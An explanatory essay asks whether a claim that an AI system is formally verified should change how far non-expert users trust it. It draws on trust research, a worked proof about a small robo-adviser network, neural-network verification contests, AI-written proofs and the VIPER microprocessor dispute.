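# Can formal verification of an AI system serve as a trust signal for non-expert users?

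## Trustworthiness, trust, reliance and cues

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined range. Engineers have long applied it to hardware and software, and have more recently applied it to AI systems, including neural networks. Because a proof also covers untested inputs, experts regard it as the strongest assurance available. Most people who use AI systems cannot read such a proof. Psychological research can examine whether hearing about a proof affects their trust, but whether it should affect their trust depends on the evidence.

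Suppose a customer of an online bank wants to invest an inheritance. The bank offers an automated adviser, a program that asks about her finances and appetite for risk and then invests for her. The sign-up page says the adviser has been "mathematically verified". She has no training in mathematics or computing and cannot inspect the program, but she must decide how much money it should manage. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, put people in roughly this position in an experiment. They point out that such proofs are as opaque to non-experts as the AI system itself. In this example, the bank's engineers have proved only that the adviser recommends a low-risk portfolio to anyone who declares an aversion to risk, whatever else that person enters in the form.

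### What the customer judges and what she does

Actual trustworthiness is how far a system meets the standards that matter to its user. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a list of requirements. The user's standards are the items on the list, and the facts about the system determine which items it meets. Two people can therefore be right to trust the same system to different degrees. Suppose a program detects skin cancer with 95 per cent accuracy on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90 per cent, the program may be trustworthy for the first but not the second. The bank customer's list might include respect for her attitude to risk, low fees, decent returns and discretion with her data.

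Perceived trustworthiness is her own assessment of the items on that list, based on what she can find out. She starts with no judgement on any of them, then decides that the system meets some and fails others, and usually many remain undecided.

The standards body ISO defines trustworthiness differently, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable manner". Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, reword this to make trustworthiness something observers attribute to a system that meets their expectations. They still have to distinguish whether the system has the necessary characteristics from whether an observer can infer them from outward signs, and this distinction is crucial for the bank customer.

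Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), whose definition Schlicker and colleagues adopt, instead define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See prefer to call trust an attitude because this distinguishes it from the beliefs that precede it and the intentions and behaviour that follow. Something can intervene at each step in that sequence. For example, the customer believes that the adviser heeds what she says about risk, feels confident in the adviser, intends to invest half her inheritance, and makes the transfer.

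Uncertainty is essential to the definition. Bisconti and colleagues argue that trust would be unnecessary if a system were fully predictable. A mathematician who had checked the bank's proof line by line would have little need to trust the adviser on the property it covers, but the customer would still need to.

Reliance is behaviour that depends on the system, such as following its advice or letting it manage one's money. Here it is measured by the figure in the box. Schlicker and colleagues place two thresholds between the customer's judgement and that figure. She is willing to trust once she has ticked enough lines on her list, and how many is enough depends on her general readiness to trust. Whether she then acts depends on a second threshold, which rises with what she stands to lose and falls with what she might gain. She might readily hand over a few hundred euros but keep back the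 inheritance, even though her opinion of the adviser is the same in both cases.

So people's reliance on a system may not match their trust in it. A customer whose bank has dismissed its human advisers may use the automated one while thinking poorly of it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on how people use AI advice, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. People may also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it isn't worth the effort. Similarly, a customer may think highly of the adviser but need her money for a house deposit in the spring. An experimenter who looked only at her bank transfers would wrongly conclude that she distrusted it.

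Trust can also exceed what a system can do (over-trust) or fall short of it (under-trust). Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators showed under-trust when they rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation.

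Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See add the idea of functional specificity, which means trusting each function of a system according to what that function can do. This matters a good deal for proofs. If the bank has proved only that the adviser respects customers' aversion to risk, a well-calibrated customer would be very sure of that and no surer than before about its fees or its choice of shares.

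Researchers disagree about how to measure calibration. Some compare perceived with actual trustworthiness, some compare trust with a characteristic such as accuracy, and some look at whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis treat this last behaviour as "appropriate reliance", separate from trust. Measuring it fits the bank case poorly, because the customer hands over her money once and then gets no further recommendations to accept or reject. A fairer test is whether the amount she hands over suits what the adviser can do for her.

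Schlicker and colleagues also warn against blaming the user for every mismatch. A user's assessment can be justified but inaccurate if she properly uses every cue available to her but the one that would have corrected her is missing.

### From the sentence to the judgement

The customer cannot observe the system's actual trustworthiness. She can only infer it from cues, which are pieces of information such as the look of the website, the bank's name, a friend's opinion and the claim of mathematical proof. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model of Schlicker and colleagues describes how people get from cues to a judgement, adapting older psychological work on how people judge one another. For example, someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes infers that the person is an extravert, and the accuracy of that inference depends partly on the person observed and partly on the observer.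 With an AI system, accuracy depends on whether cues are relevant and available, and on whether the user detects them and uses them properly. The statement "this system has been proved correct" can fail as a cue in any of these ways.

A cue's relevance is how strongly it is connected to actual trustworthiness. "Correct" here means "meets its specification", and the specification is the exact statement of the property the engineers set out to prove. If the specification concerns attitudes to risk, and the customer cares about those, the bank's sentence is relevant to one item on her list. It is not relevant to fees or to whether the market will fall. Its relevance also depends on whether a bank with a bad adviser could print the same words, which is the subject of signalling theory.

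A cue can change perceived trustworthiness even if it is irrelevant to the system's actual trustworthiness, but its relevance limits how accurate the resulting judgement can be. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of human-like design. A maker can give any system a human manner, whatever its abilities, and people may well trust it more as a result. An empty claim of proof could increase trust in the same way.

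Customers can read the sentence as soon as the bank prints it, but they may not have access to the specification, the proof or the name of whoever checked it. Without these, they can't examine the argument behind the claim.

The customer must also notice the statement about verification. She may miss it if the lettering is pale, if it is behind an obscure hyperlink, or if she is in a hurry. Whether she notices it also depends on what she cares about. A customer who worries about software errors might look for it, while one who worries about fees might scroll past it.

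Utilisation, the last step, means interpreting the cue correctly and giving it the right weight. The customer might take "correct" for a promise of profit, or dismiss the whole sentence as advertising. She might also understand it but weigh it badly. Schlicker and colleagues describe errors such as giving a few personal experiences more weight than large-scale testing, and giving early failures more weight than later ones. If the adviser loses money in its first month, she might lose confidence in it even if it has never violated the property that the engineers proved.

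The sentence also reaches her second-hand. Engineers chose a property, software searched for a proof, and somebody in marketing condensed the result into two words. Schlicker and colleagues call this kind of information a secondary cue, because it comes from another party's assessment of the system and reflects that party's standards. Secondary cues are useful because most people lack the expertise to examine an AI system and can base their trust on the verdict of someone who has examined it. But such cues can be dishonest, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, or honest but incomplete. The engineers' definition of correct behaviour may omit most of what the customer wants, and she can't know this unless someone shows her that definition. She therefore has to judge the people who vouch for the adviser as well as the adviser itself.

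The model is a conceptual proposal. Schlicker and colleagues ask for empirical tests of each part and concede that people may not know which cues they used. The model is useful for studying proof claims because it separates failures that a single trust score would combine. The average score might be the same whether nobody noticed the bank's sentence or everybody noticed it and thought it was jargon.

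### Two routes to an opinion

The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology, partly explains how a person uses a cue that she cannot check. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, distinguish two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route she weighs the merits of its content, and on the peripheral route she responds to something else, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. In their example, a treasury secretary proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new system, while another favours the plan largely because the secretary seems credible. Petty and Cacioppo call careful thought about the issue itself "elaboration" and treat it as a matter of degree, with the two routes at the ends of the scale.

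The route a person takes depends on her motivation and ability. The bank customer is highly motivated, because she could lose her inheritance, but she can barely follow a proof. According to Petty and Cacioppo, someone who wants to scrutinise a message but cannot may have to fall back on simple cues, such as the credibility of its source. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) applies theories of this type to AI and describes several rules of thumb that cues can trigger. People defer to authority, for instance when they see that a regulator has certified a system, and they may take numerical explanations as a sign of an intelligent algorithm. The word "mathematical" could trigger a similar rule, that anything mathematical must be reliable.

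People can still reason carefully on the peripheral route. Petty and Cacioppo would place there a listener who reasons that a speaker arguing against his own interests is probably sincere, because the listener is thinking about the speaker rather than examining the arguments. A customer who asks herself whether a regulated bank would risk lying about a proof is doing much the same, and she may be reasoning well. Liao and Sundar sort rules of thumb by whether they are founded, meaning that evidence supports them and they are likely to hold in the case at hand. They think it unrealistic to expect people to do without rules of thumb altogether.

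The central route is still partly open to her, because she can understand a plain statement of what the proof shows, although she cannot follow the proof itself. If the bank writes that the adviser always recommends a low-risk portfolio to customers who say they are averse to risk, she can ask whether that was her worry and whether she and the bank mean the same thing by "low-risk".

The same words may affect different readers differently. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement set in majestic mountains. For teenagers who smoke for the sake of their image, the rugged scenery is a real argument for the brand. For non-smokers over fifty, it is at most a pleasant backdrop that makes them briefly like the brand. "Mathematically verified" could likewise be an argument to a reader who knows the term and only a favorable cue to one who does not. It might also prompt a curious reader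 to look up the details, in which case its main effect is to make her think more.

According to Petty and Cacioppo, attitudes that rest mostly on peripheral cues fade sooner, give way more easily to counter-argument and predict behaviour less well than attitudes that rest on careful thought about the arguments. If the bank's claim impresses the customer only by how it sounds, we would expect the customer to answer a questionnaire favourably, but the attitude to fade and have little effect on what they do with their money.

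### The question in three parts

Whether formal verification can serve as a trust signal is therefore three separate questions: whether news of a proof changes how trustworthy the customer thinks the adviser is, whether it changes how much money she hands over, and whether it should.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The user's opinion of the adviser may improve without her moving any money, because the stakes are too high or the impression too shallow. She might also move the money while her overall view of the adviser stays much the same, since a proof that rules out one kind of loss could make the transfer look less risky. A study of both opinion and behavior therefore needs to measure each separately.

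Establishing what the customer ought to do requires a different kind of evidence. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the provider uses it truthfully, if it reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, and if it leads its intended users to a well-calibrated judgement. Testing the last condition would require varying the system's quality and checking whether trust rises and falls with it. If an experiment found only that people trust the adviser more after reading a proof claim, it would show that the claim is persuasive, but a claim the bank had made up would be equally persuasive to readers who cannot check a proof.

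## What a proof about an AI system establishes

Even a bank with a genuine proof could mislead its customers if they thought the proof covered more than it does. The easiest way to see how much a proof covers is to work through one, and an adviser with only two inputs is small enough to verify by hand.

### Verifying a small adviser

Suppose the adviser looks at two numbers. One is the customer's tolerance for risk, r, which the sign-up form scores from 0 to 1. The other is her age, a, scaled so that 0 stands for 18 and 1 for 98. From these it computes the share of her money to put into stocks:

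share = 0.2 + 0.8·max(0, r − 0.2) + 0.3·max(0, 0.5 − a)

Everyone gets at least 20 per cent in stocks. A risk tolerance above 0.2 adds to this, and so does being younger than 58. The formula is a tiny neural network with two units, while a real one may have thousands or millions. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, very often the "max(0, …)" used here, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

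The engineers first write the property as a formula. "The adviser recommends a low-risk portfolio to anyone averse to risk" is too vague for a proof, so they have to define "averse to risk" and "low-risk portfolio". Say they count a person as averse to risk if r is at most 0.3, and a portfolio as low-risk if its stock share is at most 0.45. The property is that for every r from 0 to 0.3 and every a from 0 to 1, the stock share is at most 0.45.

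They cannot try every pair of numbers, because there are infinitely many. Instead they look for a customer who breaks the rule. They write down the network, together with the opposite of the property, as a list of constraints:

- r lies between 0 and 0.3, and a between 0 and 1
- p = max(0, r − 0.2)
- q = max(0, 0.5 − a)
- share = 0.2 + 0.8p + 0.3q
- share > 0.45

They give the list to a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying all the constraints at once. Any solution describes a risk-averse customer with too much in stocks. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds for every customer in the range.

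Each "max" is either zero or the expression inside it, so the solver has four cases to consider.

| Customer | Share of stocks | Largest share in this case |
|---|---|---|
| r up to 0.2, a of 0.5 or more | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| r up to 0.2, a below 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.3(0.5 − a) | 0.35 |
| r from 0.2 to 0.3, a of 0.5 or more | 0.2 + 0.8(r − 0.2) | 0.28 |
| r from 0.2 to 0.3, a below 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.8(r − 0.2) + 0.3(0.5 − a) | 0.43 |

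The share never exceeds 0.43, so no customer satisfies the last constraint along with the others. That proves the property.

Suppose the bank wants to promise a share of at most 0.40. The engineers change the last constraint to "share > 0.40" and run the solver again. This time it finds a solution at r = 0.3 and a = 0, which describes an 18-year-old at the upper edge of the risk-averse group. This person's share is 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.43. Engineers call this a counterexample, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it. The bank must either change the network or keep the weaker promise.

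Testing could easily have missed the problem. Suppose the engineers had tried the adviser on the records of existing customers, none of them under 26, so that a was always 0.1 or more. The largest possible share would then be 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.40, so every test would pass, however many they ran. Random tests would do better, but the counterexamples fill only 1/160 of the range, so a hundred random tests would miss all of them slightly more than half the time. A few thousand would almost certainly find one in this network. In a network that reads photographs, with thousands of inputs, random tests cover almost none of the range.

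### Larger networks

Each further unit doubles the number of cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on an annual contest between programs that verify neural networks. One of its standard problems is a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, which would mean 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

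Verification programs therefore try to avoid going through the cases. For risk-averse customers, p lies between 0 and 0.1 and q between 0 and 0.5. Putting the upper ends of both ranges into the formula for the share gives 0.43. In a deep network this shortcut overestimates, because it assumes that all the units can reach the ends of their ranges together, even where an input that raises one lowers another. If the overestimate is still below the limit, the property holds. Otherwise the program splits the problem into smaller pieces and calculates new ranges for each. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 contest, works broadly like this. The splitting can take longer than the engineers are willing to wait, which leaves them with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

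A verification program can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The organisers of the contest give 10 points for a correct verdict and take away 150 for a wrong one. They seldom know the right answer beforehand, so when two programs disagree, they accept the verdict that a property fails only if it comes with a working counterexample. They also set some problems as traps, including a group in which every property is false and the counterexamples are well hidden. A program that reports a proof for one of these probably has a bug.

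Engineers can reduce this risk by having a program write out every step of its proof and passing the proof to a checker, which tests mechanically whether each step follows. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker is a small piece of code that engineers have also verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting through. Someone still has to inspect the document submitted to the checker, because several checkers will process an incomplete proof in which the author has marked a missing step with a word such as "sorry" (Nagashima, 2026, *ProofStudio*).

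### What the proof leaves open

Even if the engineers made no mistakes and the bank's property is true, the specification may not express what the customer wants. If she scores 0.35 for risk tolerance, she may think of herself as cautious, but the proof does not apply to her and the adviser can put up to 47 per cent of her money into stocks. If she scores 0.3, the limit protects her from a large holding of stocks, but the adviser could stay within it and still put the rest of her money into risky bonds.

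Specifications are easy to get slightly wrong. Tausch and colleagues illustrate verification with a robo-adviser that should recommend riskier portfolios only to users who explicitly say they are comfortable with risk. Their formula says that risk-averse users get a low-risk portfolio and risk-seeking users get a possibly high-risk one. It places no condition on users who are neither, so an adviser could give them high-risk portfolios and satisfy the formula while violating the original requirement. The formula is only an illustration, but a solver would have accepted it despite this gap.

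Nagashima distinguishes verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which checks whether the statement captures what people need. One worked example in *ProofStudio* is a program that sorts a list. Requiring only that the output be in order is not enough, because a program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. The specification must also require every item to appear in the output as often as in the input. Such a missing requirement is fairly easy to spot for a sorting program but much harder for a financial adviser.

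A proof also rests on assumptions about the system's surroundings. The proof above assumes that r lies between 0 and 0.3 for a risk-averse customer. If a fault in the sign-up form sent her score as a percentage, so that r was 30, the formula would put more than 24 times her money into stocks. The proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to that input. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, recommends writing such assumptions into the statement to be proved. In traditional verification, engineers show that a system M has a property P in an environment E. For a system that learned from data, Wing recommends also stating assumptions about the data D, including data the system has not yet processed. A recruiting tool that is fair to one population of applicants should ideally be fair to future ones, and someone has to define which future populations count. Wing asks how anyone can trust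 that definition, and suggests checking it by statistical methods or starting with one simple enough to inspect by hand.

The system in use may also differ from the one in the proof. If the bank retrains its adviser in March, a proof from February is about a network that customers no longer use. Computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs. Researchers also simplify systems to make them verifiable. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the proposers of one contest problem took a database tool made of several networks in a tree and trained a single larger network to replace it, because the tree was inconvenient to verify. For another problem, the proposers replaced the main part of an object detector with something much smaller. These changes are sensible for a contest, but a company that made them would have a proof about a system it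 doesn't sell.

Finally, the proof guarantees nothing beyond the stated property, so it does not cover investment returns. If the stock market lost half its value, a customer with 43 per cent in stocks would lose more than a fifth of her money, even though the adviser had behaved exactly as the engineers proved it would.

Tausch and colleagues write that verification, unlike testing, offers "an absolute level of reliability", and that a system proved correct over all its inputs can safely go into use. The word "absolute" is fair for the limit of 0.45, because the proof rules out exceptions within the stated range, which a finite number of tests could not do on their own. But the phrase is wrong as a description of the adviser, which can meet the limit and still be unreliable in most of the ways that matter to a customer. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that formal methods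 ensure reliability for the qualities that someone has verified. That claim is right, provided that the assumptions hold and the bank runs the system it verified.

### How experts rate formal methods

Specialists know about these limits and mostly value formal methods anyway. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, asked 130 prominent experts, including three Turing Award winners, 30 questions about the field's past, present and future, and collected 111 position statements. Their survey is the broadest record of expert opinion from before AI began to write proofs in large numbers. But they surveyed people who had made their names in formal methods, to mark the anniversary of a formal methods conference, and they describe the result partly as a family picture, so it is weaker evidence of what other engineers think.

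An earlier survey, Gleirscher (2018) in *Formal Methods*, covered both academics and people who build critical software. Respondents increasingly intended to use formal methods, which suggests that they thought them useful, but they also thought them hard to use. The main obstacles were scaling the methods to large systems and finding people with the skills and education to apply them.

Wing presents formal verification as a way to build end users' trust in computing systems, and notes that Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon already used it. Her reservations are mostly about AI. Verification can cover only what someone can formalise, and nobody has yet formalised some of the properties people want from AI, such as transparency or ethical conduct. Some may be impossible to formalise. Researchers have formalised fairness in several ways, some of them incompatible, so anyone who proves that a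 system is "fair" has to state which definition they used. Wing regards formal methods as one approach among many to making AI trustworthy.

Since then AI has made proofs much easier to produce, and the reservations have shifted. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof of correctness to handwritten code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the difficult part is now choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that this part needs experts, but the sorting example supports their claim. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique, but does not feel much more confident in a system when told it is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

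The verification contest supports Keles's point. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes this verdict as high-confidence but unsound. Another, NNV, offers a statistical method for networks too large for its exact one, but this method gives only probabilistic guarantees. A company could use either and tell its customers that it had put its system through a verification tool. The specialists' high opinion of formal methods therefore applies to a particular proof of a particular statement, and a customer who reads only the word "verified" sees neither the proof nor the statement.

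### What engineers can verify today

Whether the bank's claim could be genuine depends partly on the size and type of its adviser. Kaulen and colleagues list 25 groups of problems from the 2025 contest. The networks in them range from about 100 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to 138 million.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice meets set conditions in defined situations |
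| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Estimate stays within an expected range, or moves in the right direction |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Small changes to pixels do not change the label |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to pixels do not change the label |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the right class |

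The programs attempt these problems, often with a time limit of a minute or two. Inclusion in the list does not mean that a program can settle every property, and Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

The figure of 138 million parameters can also overstate what verification achieves, because many of the properties are local. For the image classifier, each property is that slight changes to some of the pixels in one particular photograph cannot change its label. A proof covers every such change to that photograph but does not cover any other photograph. The adviser's property is much broader, since it covers every risk-averse customer. Proving it is feasible because the adviser has few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five and a bank's questionnaire perhaps a dozen, so a bank with a modest network could plausibly have proved what it claims.

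The same claim would deserve much more suspicion if the adviser were a chatbot built on a large language model. These models are transformers, which are hard to verify because their internal calculations are more complicated than "max(0, …)". The vision problem uses transformers cut down to two or three layers to make them verifiable at all, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, from a collection with ten categories. Large language models have billions of parameters, and the biggest have hundreds of billions or more.

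Besides size, another difficulty is defining the inputs a proof should cover. An engineer can define "every r from 0 to 0.3", but it is far from clear how to define every way of asking for investment advice. Researchers work around this for the contest's two sentence classifiers, one for users who ask whether they are talking to a robot and the other for medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is treated as a point. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, some of them with another language model, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verification program then tries to prove that the small classifier puts every point in the box into the right class. The proof does not cover the model that produced the numbers, and a customer's own wording may fall outside the box.

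The proposers suggest using verified classifiers of this sort as filters in front of larger models. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) similarly suggests that formal methods could set guaranteed boundaries on modern language-model agents, which are nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different behaviour. The bank could pass the recommendations of any model, however large, through a few lines of ordinary code that cap the stock share at 0.45 for risk-averse customers. Engineers could verify that this limit holds whatever the model recommends, but that would prove nothing about the quality of the recommendations.

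Verification may also have limits that better tools cannot remove. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as a reason to secure AI systems by continuously monitoring and updating them. On that view, a bank that had verified its AI adviser once would still need to monitor it in use.

### Proofs that AI systems write

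Progress has been much faster with ordinary software, because language models can now write proofs that used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification start-up, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

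The project started from fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it large numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google runs fuzz tests on many open-source libraries. The project turned existing tests into specifications, so Claude had to prove that no input would cause a crash rather than try many inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 points at which a test enters a library. They establish that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes.

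The search for proofs also turned up faults that testing had missed, as it did with the 18-year-old customer. According to OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not caught, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, and Keles puts them at a billion. At either length, nobody is going to read them, so confidence in them has to come from the proof checker.

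Anthropic introduces the work by arguing that the world needs ways to prove code free of bugs, but the no-crash property is much narrower. A library that calculates interest wrongly but never crashes would satisfy it. The proofs also concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Nagashima notes that Anthropic lists the adequacy of both the specifications and the machine model among the limitations. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more common in practice. Both projects verify the compiled program, so they do not have to trust the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. This makes the system in the proof closer to the system in use, but the model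 of the machine still has to be right.

In these projects an AI system wrote the proofs, but the proofs are about other software. Pure mathematics offers a clearer example. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, in 13 million lines. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof doesn't establish anything about Claude, including whether it gives good investment advice. Mathematicians also don't need to trust Claude to accept the theorem. Kleppmann argues that a language model can produce nonsense along the way without harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A bank customer who asks Claude about her inheritance has no comparable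 way to check the answer. To verify Claude as an adviser, engineers would have to state a property of its advice and prove it about Claude's own network, and none of these projects attempts that.

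## When an unreadable proof is evidence for a layperson

The bank customer cannot follow a proof that the adviser never puts more than 45 per cent of a risk-averse person's money into stocks. She may still have good reason to act on it, just as a patient can have good reason to take a drug without understanding the trial data. The argument has three premises:

1. If a correct proof exists that the adviser has a property, the adviser has it.
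2. The customer has good reason to believe that such a proof exists.
3. The property matters to her decision.

If all three are true, she has good reason to rely on the adviser in that respect.

### What the customer can judge for herself

The first premise is true by definition if the proof's assumptions hold. Cohn observes in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that these assumptions are explicit in a formal theorem but easily overlooked in advertising. The customer therefore needs some confidence in the assumptions too. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that a correct proof exists and, if it does, 90 per cent sure that its assumptions hold. She should then be at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent, sure that the adviser keeps to the limit. She could reasonably be surer, because an adviser may keep to the limit even if nobody has proved it.

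She is the best judge of the third premise, because she knows what she is afraid of. But she can judge it only if the bank tells her which property it proved. If the sign-up page has only the words "mathematically verified", the argument fails at this premise, however good the proof is.

Evidence for one property of an AI system may bear little on another. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) gives an example from finance, describing a set of checks on an AI agent that manages investments. Audits showed that the agent's actions stayed within the permitted limits, but the evidence did not support the claim that its decisions were good. In one test, the researchers bypassed the component that was supposed to provide evidence of good decisions. The portfolio's largest fall in that test was 9.9 per cent, smaller than in any other test they compared, so someone judging by this result would have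 rated the agent highest when the evidence for its decisions was weakest.

The customer might also think that if a bank takes the trouble to prove one property, it is probably careful about the others. That inference is reasonable only if careless banks publish such claims much less often than careful ones do.

### Taking someone's word for it

The second premise is harder to establish, because the customer has only other people's word that a correct proof exists. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert does, even if she could not understand the expert's evidence. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone. If people could know only what they had personally gathered the evidence for, none of the authors would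 know the result. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, notes that Hardwig says he himself believes many things for which he has no evidence, because he lacks the time and the intellect to collect it all.

Hardwig's principle makes it reasonable for the customer to depend on experts, but she still has to work out which ones. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) identifies five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what qualified people think of their competence, interests that might bias them, and their track records.

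Some of these would help the bank customer more than others. She could not follow a debate between two verification engineers, though she might notice that one of them never answered the other's objections. She can easily see that the bank has an interest in attracting her money. As Goldman stresses, agreement is useful only if it is at least partly independent. Ten news sites that copy the bank's press release add no new evidence, but one outside engineer who checks the proof adds a lot.

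Track records are useful when people can eventually check an expert's claims. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can see whether it happens on the predicted day. She can sometimes refute a claim of proof in the same way. If a customer with a risk score of 0.2 finds half her money in stocks, she has refuted the bank's claim without knowing any mathematics. Years without such a complaint are weaker evidence in the bank's favour, since violations might be rare or customers might not look.

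### The VIPER dispute

In the late 1980s, buyers of VIPER, a British microprocessor, had to judge a claim of mathematical proof. Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed the chip for systems in which a fault could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. They described it at four levels, from what each instruction should do down to the logic gates, and wanted to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above. The sociologist MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that they announced their use of proof in a paper at the end of 1986, where they also made clear that part of the proof was unfinished.

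Companies began selling VIPER anyway. Charter Technologies, a small English firm, signed a contract to sell the software tools for it, and the technical press described the chip as mathematically free of design faults. Marketing literature advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification.

Cohn, who worked on the proofs at Cambridge, had by then completed only the first link, between the top two levels. It took six months and more than a million steps of inference. But it established little about whether the chip could calculate correctly, because both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, which did not have to be evaluated for the proof. Cohn then started on the third level, where the arithmetic matters, but stopped in 1988 after more than seven million steps without finishing that proof. She also found minor errors in the top two descriptions. The manufactured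 chips did not have these errors, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents, which meant that the proofs were about something only loosely connected to the chips.

NASA commissioned an outside review from Computational Logic, a Texan company. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that there was not enough evidence to claim a proof down to the gates. The engineers had relied largely on simulation below the levels that Cohn had covered. In a foreword to the report, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, conceded that the proof was incomplete in several areas but remained confident in the design because of informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips.

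Charter took the ministry to the High Court in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge had to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. That May a defence minister told Parliament, according to Hansard (1991), that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", but that nobody had found an error in its design. VIPER also sold badly for other reasons. MacKenzie notes that it was too slow and simple for many uses, and that buyers were reluctant to give up chips whose bugs they already knew.

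A buyer who relied on the claim in 1988 would therefore have had a bad reason to buy the chip, because the proof was unfinished. The purchase may still have been sound, since the chip seems to have worked as designed. Goldman's five kinds of evidence would have been mixed for that buyer. The laboratory had excellent credentials, but the sellers had an interest in the claim, and the press reports were hardly independent of the sellers.

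The best evidence came later, from people who could read the proofs. A layperson still had to be careful with it, because Brock and Hunt's company was developing its own verified microprocessor and so had a motive to find fault. But John Cullyer, who had led the design of VIPER, returned a draft of their report with "agreed" written repeatedly in the margin, and a layperson could see the significance of that without understanding any of the mathematics.

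### Proofs that nobody reads

Part of the VIPER dispute was about the meaning of "proof". MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, distinguishes formal proof, the standard of logicians, from rigorous argument, the standard of most mathematicians. Brock and Hunt applied the first standard, under which every step must follow from explicit rules. Someone could object that most mathematics would fail that standard.

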